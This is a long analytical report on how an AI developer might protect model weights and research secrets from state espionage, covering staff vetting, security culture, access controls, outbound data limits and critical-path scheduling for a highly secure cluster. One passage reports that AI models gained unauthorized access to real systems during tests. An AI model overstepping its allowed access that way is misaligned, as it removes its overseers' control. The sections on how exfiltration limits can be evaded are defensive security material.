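Government-wide figures are lower. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives 148 days for high-risk positions, including those that need Top Secret clearance, in the second quarter of fiscal year 2026. It projects 146 days for the third quarter, against a target of 75. But these figures leave out the slowest tenth of cases, whereas the agency's averages for company staff include every case. They also include many military recruits, and ClearanceJobs' *A simple data change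 could transform the security clearance process* (2026) points out that this makes the averages quite different from those for contractors. A developer should therefore plan on 243 days, though its own cases may well take longer because foreign ties need more checking.

Official records of waiting times are imperfect. GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, cites a 2023 review that found several of seven intelligence organizations did not record or report their processing times accurately.

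About 80 percent of government staff can start work after a preliminary vetting decision, without waiting for the final one, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). The preliminary decision relies on quick checks, such as fingerprints and a review of the applicant's form for obvious problems. For high-risk jobs, it took about 24 days in the latest quarter among the agencies that report it. The SL5 draft also allows provisional access during vetting if the company adds other safeguards. Quick checks work best against applicants with visible problems. They are less likely to catch someone planted or recruited by a foreign intelligence service, which will choose a person whose record looks clean.

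Artificial intelligence may shorten the wait. An official at the clearance agency described using it "to make these little tiny decisions" and then passing the result to a human (DiMolfetta, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, 2026). But average waits for company staff at about the same time show little sign yet of falling to hours.

### Vetting as a queue

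All of these durations are for one person. A company that has to vet a large group also has to wait for its investigators to work through the queue. If N people need vetting, the team can start c cases a month and each case takes d months, the last person finishes after about

N/c + d months.

If a developer has to vet N people, can start c cases a month and needs d months for each, vetting everyone takes about N/c + d months. With 300 people, 25 new cases a month and three months per case, it takes 300 ÷ 25 = 12 months to start all the cases and three more to finish the last, or about 15 months in total.

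Under the formula, extra money helps more when it lets the team start more cases than when it speeds up each case. Doubling the number of cases the team can start saves six months, while halving the time for each case saves six weeks. If each case took eight months, as a Top Secret clearance now does, the total would be 20 months.

A 15-month program doesn't fit into the six months that the SL5 Task Force allows for switching to SL5. In six months, the same team could finish vetting only 25 × (6 − 3) = 75 people. The other 225 would need to have finished vetting, or be well into it, before the company decides to switch.

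Hiring makes the queue longer. If the company adds ten people a month who also need vetting, and vets them as they arrive, only 15 places a month remain for existing staff. Those 300 people then take 300 ÷ 15 + 3 = 23 months. At level 5, each person is also due for rescreening after 13 months, so 300 people produce about 23 cases a month. If a repeat check takes as much work as a first one, these cases use nearly all of the team's capacity just as the first round is ending, so the company can't disband the team once everyone has been vetted.

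The company can also reduce risk sooner by first vetting the 50 people with the most sensitive access, which takes 50 ÷ 25 + 3 = 5 months. The last person in the queue still finishes in month 15, but for the final 10 months only vetted staff hold the most sensitive access.

Capacity depends on experienced investigators, who are in short supply. OpenAI and Anthropic are recruiting from US intelligence to counter state espionage (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Anthropic had 33 openings related to insider threats in 2026, up from 14 the year before, and OpenAI had 22, up from nine, according to data from the workforce data firm Revelio Labs cited in Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026). In the same article, a former US Secret Service agent says the companies still can't find enough people. A developer may therefore have to spend several months hiring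 investigators before it can start 25 cases a month.

A developer that turns to the government for vetting joins a much larger queue. The clearance agency's pending cases fell to 98,000 in January 2026, then rose as agencies and the military sent in more requests. By the third fiscal quarter, the Performance Accountability Council put the total at more than 152,000 in its supplemental figures but at 121,000 in its main report. Investigations kept getting faster during those months, but the council warns that the backlog could slow them in coming quarters.

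### Why habits have no delivery date

Changing researchers' habits is harder to schedule than vetting, which ends when the last case is finished. A company can tell its staff to stop discussing methods outside the office, but it won't know within a week whether they have stopped. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count casual conversations, conference talks and social events among the major ways that algorithmic secrets leak, and they note that technical controls alone can't prevent these leaks.

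Security habits are harder to test than a shielded room, where builders can measure how much signal gets out. A company can send its staff fake phishing emails, but it can't observe every dinner or phone call, and a single careless remark may be enough to give away a valuable method. New employees also arrive with the habits of their previous workplace. The lead time for a change in culture is the time until lapses become rare enough, but nobody has established how rare they need to be or how to measure their frequency.

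A company may be slow to change even when its staff know about a problem. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. Some of its staff had been raising concerns about security practices since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, according to five people cited in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). We can't tell from one device how much the company improved in those four years, because a determined spy may get past careful staff too. Researchers quoted by DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem*, concluded from the case that AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can access.

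The experience of one larger company, Google, gives a rough idea of how long such changes take. In late 2009, hackers in China broke into Google's network. Google responded partly by redesigning how its staff reach internal systems, so that a computer no longer gained special trust from being on the office network. Its engineers first described the new design, called BeyondCorp, in December 2014. At that point, five years after the intrusion, they were still moving staff and software over to it.

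Microsoft began its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, a few months after Chinese hackers stole US officials' email through its cloud service. In 2024 a US government review board called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate", and the company made security part of every employee's performance review. In April 2025, 17 months after the initiative began, Microsoft reported that five of its 28 objectives were nearly complete. It estimated that the work had taken the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working for 11 months.

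Both companies are far bigger than an AI developer, had years or decades of old systems to replace, and spent much of the time on engineering rather than on changing habits, so a smaller company might move faster. But neither finished within a year, even though both had just suffered a serious attack and had plenty of money and the support of top management.

### What changes in a researcher's day

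AI researchers are used to discussing their work openly, working from home and running quick experiments, and the SL5 draft restricts all of these. Researchers can't use the protected network from home, and they have to leave phones, wireless earbuds and smartwatches outside. Two authorized people must be present, so nobody can stay alone to finish an experiment.

Research also slows down. In a weight enclave, all code must be tested and signed before it runs, so researchers can't try new code immediately. They can still test ideas quickly in confined areas elsewhere on the protected network. Outside data waits in a staging area while software screens it for hidden attacks, and a person may have to review anything the software flags. A researcher who now downloads a dataset and uses it within minutes might have to wait much longer.

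Need-to-know rules limit what colleagues tell one another. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that thousands of people across the leading developers had access to the most important secrets. He thought probably only dozens at any one company needed the key details of a given breakthrough. If he is right, a company could limit the details to a small group and tell others the general idea. RAND's insight security levels apply this compartmentalization more strictly at each step from ISL2 to ISL5.

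Aschenbrenner points to quantitative trading firms as evidence that private companies can keep such secrets. People in that industry told him that an hour's conversation could give away a firm's entire advantage, yet the firms manage to keep it. This is encouraging evidence that AI developers could keep secrets from ordinary competitors, but weaker evidence that they could keep them from spies. Trading firms can also use noncompete agreements to pay departing staff to stay out of the industry for months, but California law voids these agreements for most employees. An AI developer in California can forbid former staff to reveal its secrets, but generally can't stop them from joining a rival.

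Staff who dislike the new rules may leave and take their knowledge with them, so strict measures could cause some of the leaks they are meant to prevent. Just Security warns that researchers who expect tight restrictions in the United States may choose to work abroad, and notes that China actively recruits them. Nobody knows how many would leave. A company can reduce the risk by applying the strictest rules only to people with the most sensitive access, and by telling candidates about the rules before they accept a job.

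### Does gradual tightening cost less than a sudden crackdown?

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that developers should tighten security step by step. He expects the US government to demand extreme security eventually, and thinks that imposing it "from a standing start" would slow research much more in the long run than tightening gradually. This is plausible because people can learn a few rules at a time and managers can fix the ones that cause needless delay. But he offers no measurements, and gradual tightening starts slowing research earlier.

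Whether a developer loses less research time by phasing in security rules or by imposing them all at once depends on how long staff take to adjust. Suppose the full set of rules slows research by 10 percent, a figure Aschenbrenner uses as an illustration, and the developer needs them in place in 24 months. If it tightens the rules evenly over the two years, the average slowdown is 5 percent, and it loses 1.2 months of research. If it waits, it loses nothing in those two years, but suppose that research then drops to half speed while everyone adjusts. Each month at half speed loses 0.4 months more research than a month under the same rules with practiced staff. Waiting therefore loses more research only if the disruption lasts more than three months.

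Moving staff into new offices, ending remote work and teaching people to get code signed, all at the same time, could plausibly cause three months of disruption. The disruption would also come when the developer is close to automating AI research and each month of progress is worth more. But if the date when the security is needed slips by two years, a developer that tightened security on schedule is slowed by the full 10 percent for those two years and loses another 2.4 months.

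On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person, including foreign staff in the United States, access to two of its most advanced models. According to Just Security, Anthropic couldn't screen users by nationality, so it suspended access for customers worldwide and for its own foreign employees. The government lifted the order on June 30. An existing screening system might have let US customers keep access, though Anthropic would still have needed licenses for its foreign employees. This is only one case, and it involved an export rule rather than a security program, but the disruption fits Aschenbrenner's argument that unprepared companies fare worse.

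Introducing compartmentalization gradually may reduce the disruption, but a company still has to decide whether to accept a lasting loss of productivity. A researcher who never hears about a colleague's failed experiment may repeat it, and two teams with complementary ideas may never combine them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security and productivity at ISL4 and ISL5 to conflict more sharply for secrets than for model weights, because the secrets are in conversations and documents that people use all day. They leave open whether the protection is worth the lost productivity, because the answer depends on the secret, the likely attacker and the course of AI development.

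Competition gives each company another reason to wait. A developer that accepts a 10 percent slowdown alone may fall behind its rivals, even if all of them would be better off with stronger security. Aschenbrenner sees this as a reason for common rules.

The best reason to begin need-to-know rules early is that revoking someone's access to a file doesn't make them forget what was in it. If a developer lets 1,000 people learn a method and restricts it to 50 a year later, the other 950 still know it, including any who have since left for a competitor.

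## What can be done in weeks or months, and how much does it protect?

A developer can close the easiest routes to its models and secrets without new buildings or vetted staff. It can delete stray copies of the weights, cancel the accounts of people who have left and require two people to approve sensitive access, mostly with the staff and equipment it already has. These measures stop many ordinary attacks but do much less against a state that has made the theft a priority.

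### Routes that even amateurs can use

Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judged that even OC1 attackers, the weakest class, with a few days and at most $1,000, could feasibly steal algorithmic secrets in several ways. They could use exposed credentials (passwords or access keys left where others can find them), exploit a misconfigured system, get information from a former employee, trick staff into letting them in, or tamper with the open-source software that AI developers build on. These attacks succeed mainly because the defender's people or procedures fail, so a company can often fix the weakness without new technology.

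The ratings probably overstate how easy a leading AI developer is to attack. They follow the method of RAND's 2024 study, which assumed the target was an average technology company with only basic protections. But leading developers make the same kinds of mistakes as average companies. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets software use a model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, this route to the company's models had been open for several weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took any weights.

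Misconfiguration has also caused security incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three in which its models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. An outside company's misconfigured test environment had let the models reach the internet. A similar error could let a thief in, although nobody was trying to steal anything in these cases.

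### Finding every copy of the weights

A thief needs only one copy of the weights and will look for the least protected one. That may be a copy a researcher made on another server for an experiment, or an old backup that everyone has forgotten. The developer therefore has to search its storage for every copy, delete those nobody needs and move the rest to a few servers with encryption and access controls. A stolen laptop then won't contain the weights.

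RAND treats this as a prerequisite for many other controls, because a company can't monitor or restrict a copy it doesn't know about. Its examples of misconfiguration include a 2023 case in which Microsoft's AI researchers accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, many times the size of a leading model's weights.

A developer can also plant a fake copy that no employee has reason to open, and set an alarm to go off if anyone tries to read it. These traps are cheap, but RAND notes that many experts consider them ineffective.

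Cutting the number of people with access to model weights protects against dishonest staff and attackers who take over an employee's account. At SL3, RAND would let at most 100 people run their own code on the weights through a connection that limits output. At most 50 could work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 could make copies. Some experts it interviewed thought the weights could be secure only if the number of people with access fell to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

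An administrator can revoke access to model weights in an afternoon, but some staff need that access for their work. RAND points out that many existing tools for debugging models and studying how they work require full access to the weights. A developer can immediately remove access from people who don't use it, then remove it from the others as engineers replace those tools with ones that don't require it.

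### Controlling who gets in

Many break-ins start with a fake login page. An employee enters a password and a code from a phone, and the attacker immediately uses both on the real site. A hardware security key prevents this because its response is tied to the address of the site that requested it, so a response to the fake site doesn't work on the real one.

A hardware key offers less protection if the attacker already controls the employee's laptop and waits for them to log in. RAND therefore suggests asking for the key again at every sensitive action, or after a short period such as 60 seconds. Installing software updates promptly also helps. The breach of the password manager LastPass began on an employee's home computer, through a software flaw that the maker had fixed more than two years earlier.

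Programs can't log in by touching a hardware key, so they use digital access keys, which engineers sometimes leave in their code by mistake. RAND cites an estimate that 5.5 of every 1,000 code changes on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, contain an unprotected secret such as an access key. A company can scan its code for these keys, cancel any it finds and issue new ones that expire quickly.

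With two-person approval, one stolen account or one dishonest employee is not enough to get at the weights. It works poorly if colleagues approve requests out of habit, or if an attacker controls two accounts. At SL4, RAND adds a waiting period of at least 24 hours before anyone can approve a change to the code that controls access to the weights. Without it, an intruder who had taken over several laptops could propose a change and approve it overnight. Because the waiting period is only a software rule, a developer can introduce it long before meeting the other SL4 requirements.

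When someone leaves, the company should close their accounts, collect their devices and remind them what they must keep confidential. This stops a former employee from logging in, but not from describing a method to a new employer. It also comes too late for files already taken. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2025 US indictment of a man who had uploaded confidential technical information from a large technology company before leaving to start his own firm. A review of recent downloads might reveal such a theft, but only if the company was already logging them.

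Network segmentation divides a network into parts and restricts the connections between them. An attacker who gets into the office network then has to break through another barrier to reach the servers that hold the model weights. Putting a barrier around those servers may take weeks. Dividing the entire network takes longer because engineers have to find out which programs depend on each connection before they cut it.

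### What Anthropic introduced in 2025

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) is one of the most detailed public accounts of a developer introducing such measures. It describes the security Anthropic put in place under ASL-3, a level in the company's own safety policy that is separate from RAND's SL3. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

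Anthropic's security work included more than 100 new controls. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. Access then expires automatically. Company devices run only approved programs. Engineers must cryptographically sign changes to the most sensitive code, and some changes need extra reviews. To save time, Anthropic uses its AI, Claude, to help review routine changes.

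Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights, so that a thief would need a long time to copy them and the company would have a better chance of noticing. It called these limits "preliminary" and more experimental than the other measures, and gave no figure for them. It expected to lower the limits over time until stealing the weights unnoticed became very difficult.

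Anthropic's (2026) record of policy changes gives a rough idea of how long this work took. The company published its plans for ASL-3 security in October 2024, about seven months before activation, and said that many of the measures were already in place. A developer starting with less would probably need longer for the whole package, though it could introduce some controls within weeks. It would also need enough security staff. Anthropic had 5.2 percent of its employees in security and related jobs, close to RAND's minimum for SL3 of 5 percent or two dozen people, whichever is larger.

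Anthropic narrowed the standard in the same month that it activated it. Before, the standard explicitly excluded only those insiders who were highly sophisticated and worked for a state. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic extended the exclusion to all "sophisticated insiders", which it defines as people who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. Two-person approval still makes theft harder for these employees, but Anthropic no longer has to show that its defenses would stop them, even though they are the people best placed to steal the weights.

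Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026 and now publishes its safety goals in a roadmap and its assessments in regular risk reports. The policy reached version 3.4 in July. Less is public about the controls themselves, but according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, Anthropic still enforced its outbound limits only in the network in mid-2026. Sophisticated insiders remained out of scope that August.

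### How slow does the connection have to be?

The time needed to copy a file out of a network is its size divided by the speed of the connection. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes, or 2 million megabytes, and the developer limits all outbound data to 1 megabyte per second:

2,000,000 megabytes ÷ 1 megabyte per second = 2,000,000 seconds, or about 23 days.

A 10-kilobyte description of a new training technique leaves in a hundredth of a second, so the limit does nothing to protect it.

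Even for weights, 23 days is too optimistic, because a thief doesn't need the whole file. Models still work fairly well with 4 bits per number, so if the developer stores 16, the thief can take a quarter of the data. Many models also have parts that handle different inputs, and a thief might get something dangerous by taking only some of them. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the useful size of the weights is a tenth of the actual size or less. For a 2-terabyte model that is 200 gigabytes, which would take 2.3 days to steal at 1 megabyte per second.

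The limit helps only if the developer notices the theft before it is complete. If the developer needs a month to detect and stop an intruder, the limit must be below 200 gigabytes a month, or about 75 kilobytes per second. For SL4, RAND suggests a much stricter limit, with all the data that leaves in a year totaling no more than a small fraction of the size of the weights, such as 5 percent.

| Limit on all outbound data | Time to take all 2 terabytes | Time to take a usable 200 gigabytes | Time to take a 10-kilobyte description |
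|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte per second | 23 days | 2.3 days | 0.01 seconds |
| 75 kilobytes per second | 10 months | 1 month | 0.13 seconds |
| 3.2 kilobytes per second (5 percent of the weights a year) | 20 years | 2 years | 3 seconds |

The contractors had access at Anthropic for several weeks before the outside tip, so a month is a plausible detection time. Spies may stay hidden much longer. RAND says that most advanced intruders remain undetected for years. If so, even the strictest limit in the table might not be enough.

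The limit also has to cover every route by which data can leave. Ten connections at 1 megabyte per second each could transfer the usable 200 gigabytes in under six hours, and someone who carries out a portable drive avoids the limit entirely. This is another reason to find all the copies first.

Some of RAND's experts called these limits extremely useful and thought they would barely affect legitimate work, while others considered them ineffective and very disruptive. Which view is right probably depends on what the servers do. A connection limited to one megabyte per second can carry about 250,000 tokens (word fragments) per second, enough to serve 5,000 people at once if each receives 50 tokens per second. A popular chatbot with millions of users needs much more capacity, and an intruder could try to use that capacity to send out pieces of the weights disguised as answers.

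Research servers have fewer users, so stricter limits are easier there. RAND suggests giving each approved researcher a quota of about 1 gigabyte of output a month. One person would need almost 17 years to take 200 gigabytes within that quota. An attacker who controlled the accounts of 50 approved researchers would need four months.

Protecting algorithmic secrets requires other quick measures, such as encrypting laptops and sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also warn that AI coding assistants that can read a company's entire codebase may reveal methods, through their suggestions, to employees who have no access to the original files. A developer can reduce this risk by letting the assistant read only what the employee using it is allowed to see.

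### Why one strong defense is not enough

RAND stresses that more protection against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere. Suppose, hypothetically, that an attacker can try three independent routes, each with a 30 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. Cutting the chance on one route to 1 percent lowers the overall chance to about 51 percent, but halving it on all three lowers the overall chance to about 39 percent. This example shows why a developer with little time should usually fix the obvious weakness on every route before perfecting its defense on one.

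A state's priority operation can get past most quick wins. It may use an unknown flaw to take over the system that checks the hardware keys, recruit two employees who can approve each other's requests, or tamper with the equipment that separates one part of the network from another. RAND expects a developer to have two independent layers of defense at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, each of which should hold even if the others fail completely. RAND judged in 2024 that standard products and practices could not protect an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

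Experts disagree about how much protection quick wins give. A few of those RAND interviewed thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

Quick wins can still make it harder for a state to break in. An intelligence service that finds a working password doesn't need to use a valuable software flaw that defenders don't know about. Once the easy routes are closed, it may have to use that flaw and risk the defender discovering it, which would make the flaw useless against other targets. This matters most for routine operations, where the service can choose an easier victim.

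### Do quick wins delay the slow work?

Quick wins and slow work compete for some of the same people, so a security team busy replacing logins and reviewing permissions has less time to plan a secure building. Managers may also prefer projects that show results this quarter, and a long list of completed measures can make a company seem safer than it is. RAND's general advice could reinforce the preference for quick projects, since it recommends putting mature versions of one security level's controls in place before spending heavily on the next level.

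But RAND makes an exception for a developer that has to move up several security levels within a few years. It should identify the advanced measures that take longest and work on them alongside the basic ones. Much of the slow work also needs different people from the quick wins, such as architects, builders and purchasing staff. The two kinds of work probably compete most for senior security engineers, who have to specify what the buildings and chips must do. A developer can reserve some of these engineers' time for writing those specifications before assigning the rest to quick wins.

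Some quick wins also prepare a developer for slower projects. Anthropic reported that it had to learn how data leaves its systems in order to limit outbound data, and that this improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. It described the limits as a step toward isolated networks, where it may eventually have to keep model weights. A developer that hasn't mapped these data flows would have to do so before it could isolate its network.

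The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues indicates which quick wins would survive a later redesign. It keeps two-person approval for critical operations and allows only signed code to run near the weights, so a developer that introduces these measures now can keep the procedures and habits. The list of copies and the shorter list of people with access would also remain useful, because the developer has to decide what to move into the weight enclaves and who may work there.

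The draft calls for a physical limit on the data leaving each enclave, which would have to replace any limit enforced by ordinary network software. Staff would have to carry larger transfers on encrypted drives. The new research network would have no outside connections, so the company would no longer need rules for reaching research systems from home, or most of the barriers between those systems and the office network. It would still need hardware keys and approved-software lists for its ordinary office computers.

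A measure that the developer will later discard can still be worth building if it is in use long enough. Suppose a company plans to move its research to an isolated network at the start of 2029. A simple barrier around its weight servers, finished in early 2027, would protect them for almost two years. A complete redesign of the old network, finished in late 2028, would be in use for only a few months.

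## How do the pieces fit together, and what must start now?

A developer can move its research to a secure network only when the building, the chips, the vetted staff and the approved software are all ready. Some of these jobs can be done at the same time, but others can't start until earlier ones are finished. The whole project therefore takes less time than the sum of all the lead times, but more than the longest one. Engineers often use the critical path method to find the chain of jobs that determines the finish date.

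### How the critical path method works

The chemical company DuPont and the computer maker Remington Rand began developing the critical path method in December 1956 to schedule construction projects. Kelley, Walker and Sayer (1989), in *The origins of CPM*, recall that the inventors first spoke of the "main chain". The name "critical path" came from the team behind PERT, a similar method that the US Navy used for its Polaris missile. *They wrote the book*, a history from the Project Management Institute, reports that an admiral credited PERT with saving the Polaris program a year.

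A planner first lists every job, how long it takes and which jobs have to come before it. *Appendix IV* of the scheduling guidance from GAO, an auditing office, uses the example of a new house that is almost ready for its owner. Workers need one day to set the electricity, gas and water meters. They can then test the electrical system (two days), the plumbing (two days) and the furnace and air conditioner (one day).

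The forward pass finds the earliest time each job can start, which is when the last of the jobs it depends on has finished. In the house example, all the tests can start on day two and the longest ones end on day three, so the owner can move in after three days.

The backward pass starts from that finish and finds the latest time for each job that would not delay it. The furnace test could wait until day three, but the plumbing test has to start on day two. The difference is the job's slack:

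slack = latest start − earliest start

The furnace test has one day of slack and the plumbing test has none. The critical path is a chain of jobs with no slack, and a delay to any one of them delays the finish by the same amount.

*Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* (Kelley and Walker, 1959) describes the first test of critical-path scheduling on a real project, a $10 million chemical plant. A team of six engineers divided the construction into 393 jobs and listed 156 designs and deliveries that the work depended on. Only seven of the deliveries were critical, and DuPont's usual schedulers had left three of them off their list of critical items.

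The team also calculated that DuPont could finish two months sooner at no extra cost, and another two months sooner for 1 percent more in direct costs. The increase was so small because only the critical jobs, about a tenth of the total, had to go faster. DuPont did not run the project on the team's schedule, so these savings were never tested in practice. The three missing deliveries are still a warning that experienced planners can overlook the items that matter most.

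### Which work RAND would start early

RAND's 2024 study generally advises finishing one security level before starting the next, because cost and effort rise steeply between levels. A developer near SL3 that followed this advice would not order a shielded building until its SL4 controls were mature. But RAND makes an exception for organizations in a hurry, which covers a developer near SL3 today that wants SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Such a developer may have to start the slowest measures now.

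The 2024 study leaves each organization to work out which measures those are. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are more specific in their 2026 study of algorithmic secrets. They suggest that any organization that might need ISL3 or higher within the next several years consider preparing in at least three areas:

- physical infrastructure, including secure facilities, environmental controls and access systems
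- personnel security, including screening, monitoring of behavior and procedures for people who leave
- supply chains, including audits of suppliers, lists of the components in each piece of software and checks on hardware

ISL5 adds slow work that is easier to overlook. A company has to buy equipment for its most sensitive research groups through separate suppliers, so that one compromised supplier can't reach them all. It also has to reorganize its research so that nobody belongs to more than one of those groups.

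The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review written for governments, also expects work on facilities and hardware supply chains to take years. RAND's list does not mention new chip features, but the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues treats the choice of these features as one of the earliest decisions because suppliers have to plan for them far ahead. None of these lists shows how a delay in one area would affect the others, so a developer needs a schedule to work that out.

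### A worked schedule

Suppose a developer starts work on an SL5 cluster on January 1, 2027. The durations in the table are illustrative, and the start and finish times are in months after that date. The last column shows when each job would have to start for the cluster to be ready by the end of 2029.

| Job | Months | Has to follow | Earliest start and finish | Slack | Latest start for the end of 2029 |
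|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of models, secrets and systems | 3 | Nothing | 0 to 3 | 0 | February 2026 |
| Requirements and design | 4 | Inventory | 3 to 7 | 0 | May 2026 |
| Secure chips | 30 | Design | 7 to 37 | 0 | September 2026 |
| Secure building | 24 | Design | 7 to 31 | 6 | March 2027 |
| Vetting | 15 | Inventory | 3 to 18 | 23 | April 2028 |
| Moving software to signed code | 12 | Design | 7 to 19 | 22 | July 2028 |
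| Installation | 4 | Chips and building | 37 to 41 | 0 | March 2029 |
| Trial operation and attack testing | 6 | Vetting, signed code and installation | 41 to 47 | 0 | July 2029 |

The cluster is ready after 47 months, at the end of November 2030. The critical path runs through the inventory, the design, the chips, the installation and the trial:

3 + 4 + 30 + 4 + 6 = 47 months

The building is ready six months before the chips arrive, so construction could run six months late without delaying anything else. Vetting and software have almost two years to spare.

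The end of 2028 is 24 months away and the end of 2029 is 36, so this schedule would finish 23 months after the first date and 11 months after the second. To finish by the end of 2028, the developer would have had to start in February 2025, a month before the SL5 Task Force existed. Thiergart said in May 2025 that the work was "probably about three years late", though she thought it was still possible to catch up.

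The time estimates for the chips and the building matter most, and both could be too short. The chip estimate is twice the 15 months that Google needed for its simple first chip, but new security features might take three years or more. Each extra month for the chips delays the cluster by a month. The building estimate of 24 months is nine months longer than the first buildings at Abilene took, but nobody has yet built a data hall to this standard. If the building takes 36 months, it replaces the chips on the critical path and the cluster is ready after 53 months.

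Other estimates are just as uncertain. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (Ladish, 2024), Jeffrey Ladish, who had worked on Anthropic's security team, interpreted an interim RAND report as suggesting that the research and development for SL5 could take up to five years. He added that he didn't know enough to judge whether this was right. Nevo later proposed a national effort, which the White House would coordinate over two to three years, according to the version on the website of IFP, a US think tank.

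### Short jobs on the critical path

The inventory and the design take only seven of the 47 months and need few people, but neither has any slack. If the inventory takes six months instead of three, the cluster is ready three months later, just as if the chips had arrived three months late. Managers are more likely to notice late chips, since the order involves a contract and a lot of money, while an inventory can slip because two engineers are busy with other work.

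These jobs are also the cheapest to speed up. Assigning more people to the inventory costs little, whereas a chip factory can't go much faster at any price. Paying builders to work nights would not help in this schedule, because if they finished the building in 18 months instead of 24, it would stand empty for a year while the developer waited for chips.

Kelley and Walker turned this into a general procedure. The planner estimates the cost of shortening each critical job and starts with the one that costs least per month saved. As that job gets shorter, other jobs become critical too. Here, a developer could gain up to six months by getting the chips sooner. After that, the building would be as late as the chips, so the developer would have to speed up both to save more time.

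Slack also helps when several jobs need the same people. The basic method assumes enough staff for every job, which is often untrue. The schedule for one DuPont project needed 27 mechanics when only eight were available, and allowing for the shortage made the critical path about 20 percent longer. An AI developer's senior security engineers might have to specify the building, talk to chip suppliers and move software to signed code all at once. Since the software work has 22 months of slack, they could do the specifications first.

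GAO's *Ten Best Practices* warns, however, that very large slack may mean the planner has left out a connection between jobs. The software's 22 months of slack are suspicious because engineers can't fully test code for a new chip until they have the chip. Suppose nine of the 12 months of software work can be done before the chips arrive, but the last three need the chips. The software is then ready in month 40, one month before the trial starts, and its slack falls from 22 months to one.

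On this schedule, vetting could start as late as March 2029. But vetted staff also make the developer's existing offices and networks safer, and the developer would lose almost two years of that protection by waiting until then.

### Using existing chips

A developer can avoid the 30-month wait by using chips that are already on sale and restricting what runs on them. Thiergart and colleagues suggest limiting the work to a few large programs that the developer has checked for ways to leak the weights. With the new chips removed, the schedule becomes:

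3 (inventory) + 4 (design) + 24 (building) + 4 (installation) + 6 (trial) = 41 months

The cluster is now ready at the end of May 2030, only six months sooner, because the building has become the step that determines the finish date. Even if the developer already had the chips, it would have nowhere to install them until month 31.

This route also adds software work, because engineers have to write and check those programs. The software job has 16 months of slack in this version, so it could grow from 12 months to 28 without delaying the cluster.

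The result is also weaker than full SL5, because restricted programs don't stop someone who physically opens a chip. The developer would have to rely more on guards, locked racks and two-person rules until better chips arrived.

### Closing the gap

Some jobs can overlap more than the first schedule allows. The developer can send its requirements to a chip supplier before the inventory is complete, because the SL5 draft already lists the main features. If it sends them after one month instead of seven, the chips arrive in month 31, together with the building, and the cluster is ready after 41 months. This would save as much time as giving up the new chips altogether, but the developer would have to negotiate hard and the supplier would have to agree.

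The building could also start sooner. The developer could look for land and apply for permits while engineers work on the design. It could open one hall before the rest of the site is finished, as happened at Abilene. It could also test parts of the system before the whole cluster is installed. The table adds these changes one at a time.

| Version | Ready after | Compared with the end of 2028 | Compared with the end of 2029 |
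|---|---|---|---|
| New chips, original schedule | 47 months | 23 months late | 11 months late |
| New chips, requirements sent after one month | 41 months | 17 months late | 5 months late |
| Existing chips, original schedule | 41 months | 17 months late | 5 months late |
| Existing chips, with site work starting in month 3 | 37 months | 13 months late | 1 month late |
| The same, with a first hall ready after 18 months of building work | 31 months | 7 months late | 5 months early |
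| The same, with three months of testing done before installation ends | 28 months | 4 months late | 8 months early |

None of these versions is ready by the end of 2028. A developer could meet a deadline of the end of 2029 with existing chips and a smaller first hall. A cluster with new chips would slightly miss that deadline, because the chips arrive in month 31 however quickly the building goes up. Even with the shorter trial, it would take 38 months to be ready. A developer might therefore open the first hall with existing chips and put the better new chips in later halls.

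Each shortcut has a drawback. Builders who start before the design is complete may have to tear out work, which is especially expensive when the walls contain shielding. A first hall may be too small to train the largest models, and testing parts separately can miss flaws that appear only when the parts work together.

The Task Force's target is easier to meet than the table suggests, because developers only need to be within six months of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The six-month trial could take place after the decision to switch. Both 41-month versions have all their equipment installed in month 35. A developer that starts in January 2027 would reach that point one month before the end of 2029, so it could just meet the later date, with new chips or existing ones. But it would be running its first full attack tests when it already needed the protection, and any serious flaw they revealed would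 delay the switch.

### Why several jobs together are likely to run late

One month is a very small margin, because the installation and the trial each wait for several other jobs. GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation* describes two jobs that each have a 60 percent chance of finishing on time. If the next step needs both, its chance of starting on time is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 percent. With three such jobs, it falls to about 22 percent.

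GAO found an extreme case at the US Coast Guard, where in early 2011 a milestone in building a large patrol ship depended directly on 57 earlier jobs and was already five days behind. Nobody had calculated the probability that all 57 would finish on time, and the program's latest review had listed only one risk.

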